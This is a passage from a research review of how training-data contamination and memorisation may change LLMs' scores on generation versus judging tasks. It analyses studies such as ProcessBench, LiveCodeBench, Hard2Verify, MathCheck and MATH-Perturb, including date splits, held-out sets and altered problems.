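The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair. If GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50% and the excess 20%.

For students based on Mistral, the average score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Results for students based on Qwen were similar. The effect therefore depends on the pair of judges and can be absent. It was weaker when the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data but was not the same model. The score was 8.9% with judges from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for text by GPT-4o, and 2.8% with older related models.

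The judges did not seem to recognise their students' responses, doing no better than about chance when asked to identify them. But the responses did contain signs of which student wrote them, since a small classifier trained to distinguish the three students was right 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up, rewriting the responses to neutralise their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

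These scores measure favouritism, not judging accuracy. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring errors by using human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. The judge wrongly preferred the student's response more often than it wrongly preferred the other response, by 17.8 points. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced this difference to 7.3 points. Even a large difference doesn't determine the judge's overall accuracy, which depends on the sum of the two error rates.

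Favouritism can raise or lower measured judging accuracy, depending on whether the favoured model wrote the better or the worse response. One subset of RewardBench pairs better responses from GPT-4 Turbo with worse ones from a small Alpaca model. A judge that favours GPT-4's style would score higher there. The same judge would score lower on another subset, where the worse response is an unhelpful one from GPT-4. Malik and colleagues found a related tendency in reward models, which ranked text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did. They used candidates from many models partly for this reason.

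Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematical questions and more on subjective ones such as writing. The generation–judging gap is usually measured on problems with definite answers, so preference leakage may matter less for it than for chatbot rankings.

### Step-labelled mathematics

Mathematics benchmarks with step labels are more directly connected to training data, because developers train process reward models on the same kind of labels and often on the same problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses problems from the public test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote new solutions, and experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 of them. The judge has to find that step or report that there is none.

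A remembered answer helps a judge more on GSM8K than on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. On GSM8K, only 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer contained an error, so a judge could tell sound solutions from flawed ones about 98% of the time by matching answers. On Omni-MATH, 51.8% of such solutions did, so matching would work about 74% of the time. Even when matching works, the judge would still have to locate the errors.

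Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K after removing every example whose problem also appeared in ProcessBench. They did not train a version that included those examples, so the effect of the overlap is unknown. The table compares their model with two other process reward models and with an ordinary chat model prompted to judge. The scores are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores zero.

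| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |

The scores of Skywork's process reward model fell especially sharply outside GSM8K and MATH, the two datasets behind most open training data for such models. Leaked problems could explain the drop, but so could other factors. The olympiad problems are harder for every judge. Zheng and colleagues also chose the Skywork model's cut-off between right and wrong steps to maximise its GSM8K score, which favours that result over the others.

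They blame the way many developers generate step labels. In Math-Shepherd's method, a step counts as good if a model continuing from it tends to reach the right final answer. This measure is unreliable on hard problems, where flawed reasoning often ends in the right answer.

New solutions do not remove every kind of familiarity either. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two judges built from Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B, which also generated 768 of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions (23%). If process reward models share the preference that Malik and colleagues observed, these judges may rate their base models' solutions too highly. That would make them more accurate on correct solutions but less accurate on flawed ones.

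No published experiment appears to measure the effect of leakage in either PRM800K or ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues had most of what they needed for one, since they could have retrained the same model with the overlapping problems included. The supply of labels that could leak is also growing. *PRMBench* (2025), another test of process reward models, contains 83,456 step labels, and a developer who trained on them would contaminate the judging test far more directly than the generation test.

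## What happens to both scores on newer or unpublished problems?

Even when nobody can search a model's training data, researchers can test the model on post-cutoff problems, which first appeared after the training data ends, or on held-out problems, which match a public benchmark in style and difficulty but remain unpublished. If the model scores lower on these than on old public problems, memory may have raised its score on the old ones. To study the gap between generation and judging, researchers would have to measure this drop on both the generation test and the judging test.

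### What each comparison assumes

A date split compares scores on problems published before and after a model's training cutoff. It assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. Comparing the gap between generation and judging scores requires the groups to be equally hard on both tests.

In the earlier worked example, heavy exposure shrinks the measured gap from 25 points to 13. Suppose researchers also test the model on newer problems that happen to be harder. The model solves 40% of them and judges 70% of the candidates correctly, a gap of 30 points. On the old problems, without a leak, it would have scored 50% and 75%. Someone who compared 13 with 30 would attribute the whole 17-point difference to contamination, although 5 of those points come from difficulty.

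Researchers can compare the model with a second one whose training ended before either group of problems appeared. If the second model's gap also widens by 5 points on the newer problems, they can subtract those 5 points from the first model's increase. This difference-in-differences method works only if difficulty affects both models equally.

A held-out set doesn't depend on dates. Its writers can match the difficulty of an old benchmark, but they have to show that they succeeded. For a judging test, they would also have to match the candidate answers, since answers with more obvious mistakes are easier to judge.

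### LiveCodeBench, problem by problem

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, dated problems across several tasks, which makes their benchmark more useful here than most date splits. They collected 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Nearly all came from two websites, LeetCode (235) and AtCoder (267). The models did four tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
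|---|---|---|
| Code generation | The problem | A program that passes hidden tests |
| Self-repair | The problem, its own failed program and the error | A repaired program |
| Test-output prediction | The problem and a test input | The correct output |
| Code execution | A correct program and an input | The program's output |

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023 than on earlier ones. The model itself was released shortly after that month. Its scores dropped on all four tasks. GPT-4o's scores also dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its official cutoff date.

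Jain and colleagues show these falls as monthly curves without stating their sizes, so it's unclear which task's scores fell most. The largest fall they put a number on is for code generation by DeepSeek's 33B base model, which solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. The zero probably exaggerates the change, because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month and the same model solved 13.9% of all problems from September onwards. The score of Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, fell less, from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

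Two comparisons suggest that greater difficulty doesn't fully explain the lower scores on newer LeetCode problems. Results on AtCoder stayed fairly smooth over the same months, except perhaps in May and June, and several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, showed no drastic change on the newer problems. AtCoder is a control only for code generation and repair, because the other two tasks used only LeetCode problems.

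The four drops in score are also not independent evidence. The self-repair score counts a problem as solved if the first program or the repaired one works, so it includes the code-generation score. The code-execution test used problems only up to November, so it covers only a short period after the drop.

A leak could still help with each task. For test-output prediction, Jain and colleagues used the example inputs from the LeetCode problem pages, which normally show the outputs too. A model that had memorised the page would therefore have seen the answer, even if no solution had leaked. In code execution, a model that recognised the program could recall the program's purpose instead of tracing each line.

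The model doesn't judge a candidate in any of these tasks. Self-repair comes closest, but the prompt states that the program is wrong. The results show that contamination can affect tasks other than the one a problem was published for, but not whether it would raise judging accuracy more or less than it raises the generation score.

### How much of the fall came from harder problems?

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) quotes GPT-4o's public leaderboard score on test-output prediction as 73.5% for all 442 items, which run from May 2023 to April 2024. The benchmark's original paper reports 68.9% on the 254 items from September 2023 onwards. Together, these scores give a rough estimate of 79.7% on the 188 earlier items, calculated as (442 × 73.5 − 254 × 68.9) / 188.

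| Model | Approximate cutoff listed | May–August 2023 (calculated) | September 2023 onwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 79.7% | 68.9% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | April 2023 | 53.7% | 44.8% | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | April 2023 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | October 2021 | 56.4% | 52.9% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | April 2023 | 56.6% | 58.7% | −2.1 |

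The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is the best control because its training data ended long before any of these contests. Its score fell by 3.5 points, so the later items were probably a little harder. Subtracting this from the drop in GPT-4o's score leaves about 7 points that contamination might explain. Using the average drop of 4.2 points for the eight other models in both lists gives nearly the same estimate.

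The estimate is fragile, however. It would be 2 points with Gemini as the only control and 13 with Claude. Gemini's actual cutoff could also be later than listed, so it might have been trained on some of the problems. GPT-4o may have been trained on the problems from September and October, which would make its measured fall too small. The calculation also assumes that the leaderboard used the same model outputs as the paper.

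Han and colleagues also report a test that is closer to judging, on problems the model should not have seen. Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff they list as December 2023, wrote 20 programs for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems from January 2024 to February 2025. A program picked at random was correct 33.9% of the time. The model then predicted the correct outputs for a few test inputs, and software ran the programs to see which ones matched the predictions. Picking a program this way raised the success rate to 54.2% with an older method, CodeT, and to 57.4% with Han and colleagues' method.

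So the model's checks were informative on problems published after its training cutoff, and memory of those problems is unlikely to explain this. But the checks also relied on software to run the programs, and choosing the best of 20 candidates is a different task from labelling each one right or wrong.

### When date splits mislead

Scores can fall after a model's training cutoff even without a leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five flagship models on forecasting questions about events that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. When each model's questions were divided into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, the pattern auditors usually read as contamination.

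A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie call this recency and prove that scores alone can't separate it from leakage. After the cutoff, the observed error is the model's error without leakage. Before the cutoff, it is the error without leakage minus the reduction due to leakage, and many pairs of values fit the same observation. Adding questions doesn't help, because each new question has the same problem.

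Their solution is to add information from outside the scores. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. Another is the control-model comparison applied to GPT-4o above. With these methods they found one leak that showed up at a cutoff. In five models that the simple comparison would have flagged, they found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested. Recency should matter less for mathematics than for forecasting, because the rules of algebra don't change, but it could affect programming problems that depend on recent software.

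Their analysis also matters for judges that report probabilities. They score a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If memory moves the forecast a share w of the way towards the truth, the remaining error is (1 − w)² of the original, so the model gets w × (2 − w) of the largest possible benefit, or 75% when w is 0.5. A candidate's label is also 0 or 1, so the same formula would apply to a judge scored this way. If the judge would give a right candidate a 60% chance of being right without memory, and a faint memory raised this to 80%, its error would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, whereas a generation test gives no such credit for a half-remembered answer.

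Steady scores do not prove that nothing leaked. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions, spread over 26 months. They tested eight models without web search, and accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from after the cutoffs. Yet when they blanked out words in abstracts from the same kind of papers, the models usually did worse on newer ones. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set, and three other models fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points in another. The fall on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a model reworded the problems.

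The papers were probably in the training data but helped only when the question repeated their wording. In that case, a flat score on the reworded questions would be accurate, even though the source had leaked. Or the newer questions may have been slightly easier, which would have hidden a small effect. Either way, a date split on one kind of question doesn't show what happens on another, such as a judging test with newly written candidates.

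*InteractBench* (2026) is a more recent example of steady scores. It tests models on contest programming problems in which the program doesn't start with all the information. It averages the scores of six model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, over all problems released from a given year onwards, then repeats this with later starting years. The averages changed gradually, with no sudden fall. This is weak evidence against contamination, because each average covers many years, which would make a fall that affected only some of them harder to see.

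*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), an older study, used a better test than dates alone. It examined GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on problems from two programming sites, Codeforces and Project Euler. On problems from before the September 2021 training cutoff, the models did better when the problem appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This association disappeared for later problems. If it had arisen because people posted easier problems more often, it should have continued after the cutoff. Copies of a problem therefore seem to have helped because they were in the training data. The same test would work for judging accuracy.

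### Judging recent olympiad proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured solving and judging on the same recent problems. They collected 80 problems from sources they date from July 2024 to July 2025, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American university contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions step by step, without web search. The researchers discarded badly written solutions and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total.

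Annotators with mathematical training labelled every step, and each solution went through three further reviews. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error, lacks justification or depends on an earlier wrong step. Most of the solutions (78.5%) answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so a judge usually has no final answer to match from memory. The judge could still compare the steps with a proof it remembers.

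Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of the model's steps that were right (the solve rate) with the share of steps that it labelled correctly (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher, with few exceptions. They take this as a sign that verifying a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

The two rates are not on an equal footing, however. A judge that accepts every step gets a verification rate exactly equal to the solve rate. In general:

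verification rate − solve rate = (wrong steps caught − right steps rejected) / all steps

A judge's accuracy therefore exceeds the solve rate if it catches just a few more real errors than it flags falsely. The results below are calculated from the published rates and cover each model's judgments of all 200 solutions, not just its own.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy on steps | Whole solutions labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy on solutions |
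|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.9% | 70.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 33.5% | 57.0% |
| Accepts everything | 58.1% | 50% | 21.0% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 41.9% | 50% | 79.0% | 50% |

Of all the steps, 58.1% were right. Llama 3.3 70B labelled more than that share correctly, even though it missed about 90% of the wrong steps. By the paper's measure, verifying would seem easier than solving even for this judge.

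The steps in a proof also aren't independent tests. If a proof goes wrong at step 4 of 10 and every later step depends on that one, the solve rate is 30%. A judge that finds this error and rejects everything after it labels all ten steps correctly, so one correct decision accounts for 70 points of its score.

Whole solutions are a fairer unit, but their scores also need to be corrected for chance. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were right in every step, so a judge that rejected every solution would be 79% accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled only 67% of the solutions correctly, but its balanced accuracy was 78.2% because it accepted 41 of the 42 right solutions and rejected 93 of the 158 wrong ones.

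The advantage for judging remains after this correction. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, or 5.6%. Its balanced accuracy rescales to 56.5%, about 51 points above its generation score. This gap compares generation on its own solutions with judging on all three models' solutions, and the strict rule for a correct proof keeps the generation score low. But it is decent evidence that a model can judge much better than it solves on recent problems where answer matching rarely helps.

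Hard2Verify has no matching set of older problems, so it can't show how much contamination changes the gap. Pandit and colleagues do compare it with the older ProcessBench. At finding the first wrong step, a 72-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, candidate solutions from stronger models, and more proofs, and any of these could explain the drop without a leak.

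### Unpublished twins of old benchmarks

Held-out sets avoid some of these difficulties, but the best-known ones tested models' own answers rather than their judging. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new human-written problems designed to match GSM8K. The first version reported accuracy drops of up to 13%, which a revised version reduced to 8%. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorization caused part of the difference. Many leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

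In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes and colleagues (2024) developed a method for building such sets, which they call Retro-Holdouts, long after a benchmark's release. The method includes statistical tests of whether the new questions can be distinguished from the old ones. They applied it to part of TruthfulQA, tested twenty models, and found scores on the public questions inflated by up to 16 percentage points.

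Neither project asked models to judge candidate answers, and no published study appears to have run a judging task on a matched, unpublished version of a public benchmark. RewardBench 2 differs from the first RewardBench in too many ways to count as a matched version. The drops on GSM1k and TruthfulQA therefore suggest how much memory can raise answering scores, but they can't show how the gap between answering and judging scores would change unless one assumes how much judging scores would have fallen.

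A held-out set can also lose its value. Haimes and colleagues released their questions with the paper, so later models may have trained on them. Even when researchers keep a set private, they send its questions to a company whenever they test a model on that company's servers, and they have to trust the company not to train on them.

### Is a new problem really new?

Cutoff dates are often approximate. Jain and colleagues give August 2023 as the cutoff for Claude 3 in their text but April 2023 in their table of models. When a developer had not published a cutoff, they used the model's release date. This is a cautious way to find clean problems, but it puts some problems the model never saw into the "before" group, which makes a leak look smaller. Later training stages may also use newer text than pretraining.

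A contest problem can also be older than its listed date. The IMO takes its problems from a shortlist that the organisers keep secret for a year. Pandit and colleagues date the 2024 shortlist to its release in July 2025, but one problem they discuss, A1, was the first problem of the July 2024 olympiad, so solutions to it had already been online for a year. Their 80 problems also include 10 from the 2023 shortlist and 12 from the December 2024 Putnam. Zhang and colleagues list January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same cutoff, at least 22 of the 80 problems were public before its training data ended. Contest writers may also reuse ideas from older problems, so a newly written problem may not need a new solution.

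Difficulty is hard to control for because it depends on the task. LeetCode rates problems by how hard they are to program, but Han and colleagues point out that a hard problem can have a test input whose output is easy to predict. A method that writes and runs code predicted 43.9% of the outputs in the hard group when they sorted items by LeetCode's ratings, but only 23.7% when they sorted by how hard each input was. Similarly, matching old and new problems by how often models solve them wouldn't guarantee that their candidates are equally hard to judge.

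A model with live web access can also look up a solution published after its training ended, so a date split is unreliable unless researchers turn search off. Few problems are safely new. Han and colleagues had to cut LiveCodeBench's 442 test-output prediction items to 76 to reduce the risk of contamination, and they note that nobody has updated this part of the benchmark for newer models.

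## What do altered and computer-generated problems reveal?

Post-cutoff and held-out problems are hard to match to an old benchmark in difficulty. Altering the old problems makes matching easier, because each new problem has an original to compare it with. If a model has memorised the original, the alteration should make that memory less useful and lower the score. But some memories remain useful after an alteration, and many alterations also make the problem harder.

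### Four kinds of alteration

In the earlier pencil problem, there are 5 boxes of 12 pencils, 43 are handed out and 17 are left. Researchers could alter it in four ways:

| Alteration | Example | Answer | Memory that stops helping | Memory that can still help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Five boxes hold a dozen pencils each. How many remain after a teacher gives away 43?" | 17 | The exact wording | The answer and the solution |
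| New numbers | 6 boxes of 12, with 43 handed out | 29 | The answer | The method |
| New method | "What is the smallest number of boxes that could hold the remaining pencils?" | 2 | The answer and the last step | The earlier steps |
| Generation by program | A program draws all three numbers at random | Varies | Any stored problem | The general procedure |

Each kind of alteration can also change a problem's difficulty. Rewording can add a clue or an ambiguity, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. A problem altered to require a different method is usually harder, so a lower score isn't by itself evidence of memorization. Program-generated problems tend to share a fixed form, so they may test a narrower skill than the original benchmark.

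The same alteration can affect solving and judging differently. Rewording a problem may stop a model from reciting a solution, but a judge that has memorized the answer, 17, can still match it to the last line of a candidate. In the earlier worked example, if rewording removed all the help with solving but the judge still relied on memory for its verdict on 90% of the exposed candidates, the gap would widen from 25 points to about 32. An altered benchmark can therefore distort the gap even if contamination no longer affects its generation score.

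### MathCheck: four tasks on four versions

In *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined altered problems with judging tasks in a benchmark called MathCheck. They took 129 problems from GSM8K and wrote three altered versions of each. In one original problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model has to find the total, which is 3. The first alteration rewords the problem. The second adds an irrelevant detail, such as golden thread that the tailor considers and rejects. The third changes the question so that the model is given the total of 3 bolts and has to find the amount of blue fibre, which is 2.

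For every version, the model does four tasks:

- In problem solving, it works out the answer.
- In answerability judging, it decides whether the problem gives enough information. Half of these problems lack a necessary condition.
- In outcome judging, it decides whether a solution's final answer is right.
- In process judging, it finds the first wrong step in a wrong solution.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the altered problems, and three graduate students checked them. The students accepted 93% of the reworded problems, 87% of the problems with an irrelevant detail, and 91% of the problems with a changed question. The full benchmark has 3,096 items.

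Zhou and colleagues altered the problems to test robustness, arguing that a model that understands a problem should cope with different tasks and versions of it. They also suggest that their method mitigates contamination, and report that MathCheck scores track scores on the unpublished GSM1k more closely than GSM8K scores do. However, MathCheck scores include three kinds of judging, so the closer match may have little to do with the alterations.

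The table compares outcome judging on the original problems with the average over the three altered versions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Solving, all four versions | Outcome judging, original | Outcome judging, altered | Change in judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 91.8 | 89.5 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.8 | 88.9 | 87.4 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | −5.1 |
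| Llama 3 70B | 90.1 | 85.4 | 84.3 | −1.1 |

Judging scores fell for all four models, but mostly by small amounts. The original problems have 258 outcome-judging items, so a 2-point change corresponds to about five items, and the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The published tables average solving scores over the four versions, so they only limit how much solving could have changed. GPT-4o averaged 95.0%. Even if it solved every original problem, it solved at least 93.3% of the altered ones, a fall of at most 6.7 points. Its judging score fell by 2.3 points, so the gap could have widened by at most 4.4 points. If its solving score didn't change, the gap shrank by 2.3 points.

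The tables also give the combined change in the other three tasks, which are solving, answerability judging and process judging. Their average fell by 3.9 points for GPT-4o, 4.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.9 for Llama, more than outcome judging fell for those models. For Claude, the average fell by 3.2 points, less than outcome judging did. If solving followed this average, the gap widened by about 2 to 4 points for the first three models and shrank by about 2 for Claude. This is weak evidence, because the answerability and process judging tasks could account for most of the falls.

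The two scores also use different metrics. The solving score is accuracy, while the outcome-judging score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct) and recall (the share of cases with that label that the judge finds). When half the candidates are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of 33%. The difference between the two scores is therefore not the generation–judging gap as defined earlier.

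Even a precise measurement would be of little use in determining whether judges match answers from memory. Zhou and colleagues labelled the solutions by their final answers, and two of the three alterations keep the original answer. A judge that remembered the answer to the robe problem could use it on those two versions. All four models had their lowest average over the four tasks on the third alteration, where the old answer is wrong. But that alteration often requires working backwards, so the lower averages could be due to greater difficulty.

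MathCheck also shows that training can change the gap between solving and judging without any known leak. The base version of DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 49.8 on solving and 44.0 on outcome judging. The version further trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.5 and 45.1. Solving rose by almost 30 points and judging by about 1, which widened the gap from 5.8 to 34.4 points. Heavy training on solutions can therefore produce the same pattern that leaked solutions might.

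### New numbers and new methods

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote a simple and a hard variation of each. The simple version changes numbers or other inessential details, so the original method still works. The hard version also changes the problem only slightly, but the original method no longer works and a more difficult one is needed. Both versions have a different answer from the original.

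Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from December 2024. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's wrong answers on the hard version that matched the original problem's answer.

| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration | Errors repeating the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 16.4% |
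| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

Huang and colleagues designed the hard version's problems to be more difficult, so the large drops there reflect difficulty as well as memorization. The simple version is a better test of memorization, and most of the drops there were small. The earlier Functional MATH set, which puts new numbers into templates made from MATH problems, had produced relative drops of 58% to 80%. Huang and colleagues regard the smaller drops as a sign of progress in newer models.

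Of their 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers can legitimately train on, and 115 come from its test set. On average over the 18 models, simple alterations lowered scores by 4.2 points on the training problems and by only 0.1 on the test problems. MetaMath accounts for part of the difference. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems but 7.3% of their simple alterations, while its score on test problems rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Without MetaMath, the average drop is 3.0 points on the training problems and 0.3 on the test problems.

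One would expect this if the models had memorised some training problems and few test problems. However, the two groups contain different problems, so their alterations may differ in difficulty. Each test problem also accounts for almost 0.9 points, and three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) lost more than 5 points on the test problems too. Still, comparing training with test problems helps to separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, and researchers could make the same comparison for judging.

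Models rarely repeated the old answer. On the hard version, such errors made up less than 10% of all errors for 15 of the 18 models, and the other three made few errors overall. Each model repeated the old answer on 5 to 18 of the 279 problems. GPT-4o did so on 14, which lowered its score by at most 5 points.

Memorisation can also cause wrong answers that differ from the original problem's answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. Usually the model applied the old method without checking that it still worked, or ignored the changed condition. These attributions are judgements, and a model that had never seen the original problem could also misread the altered one.

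To test how much a perfectly remembered solution could help, they also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking the altered question. For comparison, they used a random solved problem from the same subject instead. On the simple version, GPT-4o scored 77.1% with the original problem and 63.1% with the random one. A model that has access to the original solution and can adapt it can therefore still benefit from it after the numbers change.

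This seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that contaminated models' scores fell back to the baseline when the numbers in the problems changed. Those models were very small and could recite solutions but hardly do mathematics, so they probably couldn't adapt what they had memorised. A larger model might be able to, although recalling a solution from training is harder than reading it in the prompt.

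On the hard version, the original solution turned 41 of GPT-4o's wrong answers into right ones and 31 of its right answers into wrong ones. For o1-mini, the numbers were 24 and 24, so its score didn't change even though 48 of its answers switched between right and wrong.

### Offering the old answer as a candidate

Researchers can directly test whether a judge matches answers from memory by presenting the original answer as a candidate for an altered problem. A judge that works through the altered problem should reject this answer because it is no longer correct, while one that matches from memory should accept it.

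In a problem from Huang and colleagues, ten people sit around a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. In the original version, the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three still have to sit together, but now the person in the middle must present second. This happens in a third of the cases where they sit together, so the answer is 1/36.

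Claude 3.5 Sonnet once answered 1/12 to the altered version. In 20 further attempts, it was wrong half the time, and 30% of those mistakes came from the same confusion.

Suppose a judging test for the original problem has two candidates, 1/12 (right) and 1/10 (wrong). The table shows how a careful judge and a judge that compares candidates with the old answer would score on the altered problem, depending on which parts of the test the researchers rebuild.

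| Candidates for the altered problem | Careful judge | Judge matching the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 labelled right, 1/10 labelled wrong (nothing rebuilt) | 50% | 100% |
| 1/12 and 1/10, both labelled wrong (new labels only) | 100% | 50% |
| 1/36 labelled right, 1/10 labelled wrong (one new candidate) | 100% | 50% |
| 1/36 labelled right, 1/12 labelled wrong (stale candidate) | 100% | 0% |

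If researchers alter a problem but keep the original candidate answers and labels, the test rewards memory and penalises careful judging. If they correct only the labels, none of the candidates is correct, and a judge that rejects everything scores 100%. They therefore have to add a correct answer to the altered problem and relabel the others. If the candidates include reasoning, researchers also have to recheck every step, because a step that was valid for the original problem may not be valid for the altered one.

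The stale answer has a drawback as a test. 1/12 is also what a judge would get by overlooking the new condition, so a judge with no memory of the original might accept it too. One remedy is to compare it with other wrong answers:

stale excess = share of old answers accepted − share of other wrong answers accepted

Researchers could calculate the stale excess for altered versions of public problems and of problems they had never published. A hypothetical judge might accept 15% of ordinary wrong answers in both groups, 30% of the old answers to public problems, and 22% of the old answers to unpublished ones. The stale excess would be 15 points for the public problems and 7 for the unpublished ones. Memory might explain the 8-point difference, but only if the old answers in both groups are equally plausible apart from any effect of memory.

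Huang and colleagues didn't ask models to judge candidate answers, so the low rate at which models repeated old answers doesn't show how often they would accept them. Models may well accept old answers more often than they repeat them. After learning replacement answers, the models that Davidson and colleagues trained almost never gave the old ones but still accepted them when judging. If old answers mislead judges more than solvers, judging accuracy on altered problems will fall further below its clean level than the generation score does, and the measured gap between the two will be too small.

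### Do altered benchmarks undo contamination?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of altering benchmarks to counter contamination. They took ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination checks and deliberately contaminated them. In the mild condition, they mixed three copies of a benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained the models on the mixture once. In the intensive condition, they trained the models on the benchmark alone three times. Intensive contamination raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 55 points, depending on the model.

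They judged each alteration by two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after the alteration. A low value suggests that the altered question tests something else.
- Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. A low value suggests that contamination still affects the score.

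Sixteen of the alterations, including synonyms, typing errors, translation, extra context and combinations of these, were meant to preserve the meaning. On GSM8K, resistance under intensive contamination was 0.737 with no alteration. The best of the sixteen, which combined added context and rewording, raised it to 0.771, with a fidelity of 0.811, so the contaminated model still got a different result from the clean one on 23% of the questions.

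The effect of translating a benchmark into Chinese varies by benchmark. Translation raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966 on RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places. It made no difference on GSM8K, possibly because GSM8K's answers are numbers, which look the same in both languages. No alteration produced a statistically significant improvement over the unaltered version on all five benchmarks.

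In the other four alterations, a stronger model wrote new questions inspired by the old ones. These alterations had high resistance, from 0.89 to 0.98, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. A model that scored 70% on two unrelated tests would get matching results on 58% of the paired questions by chance. The new questions are much less contaminated but a poor substitute for the originals.

The resistance measure probably makes the alterations look somewhat worse than they are. Sun and colleagues compared each contaminated model with the same model before any fine-tuning, so it also includes changes in results caused by the extra training in general. A clean model fine-tuned on other data would have been a better comparison.

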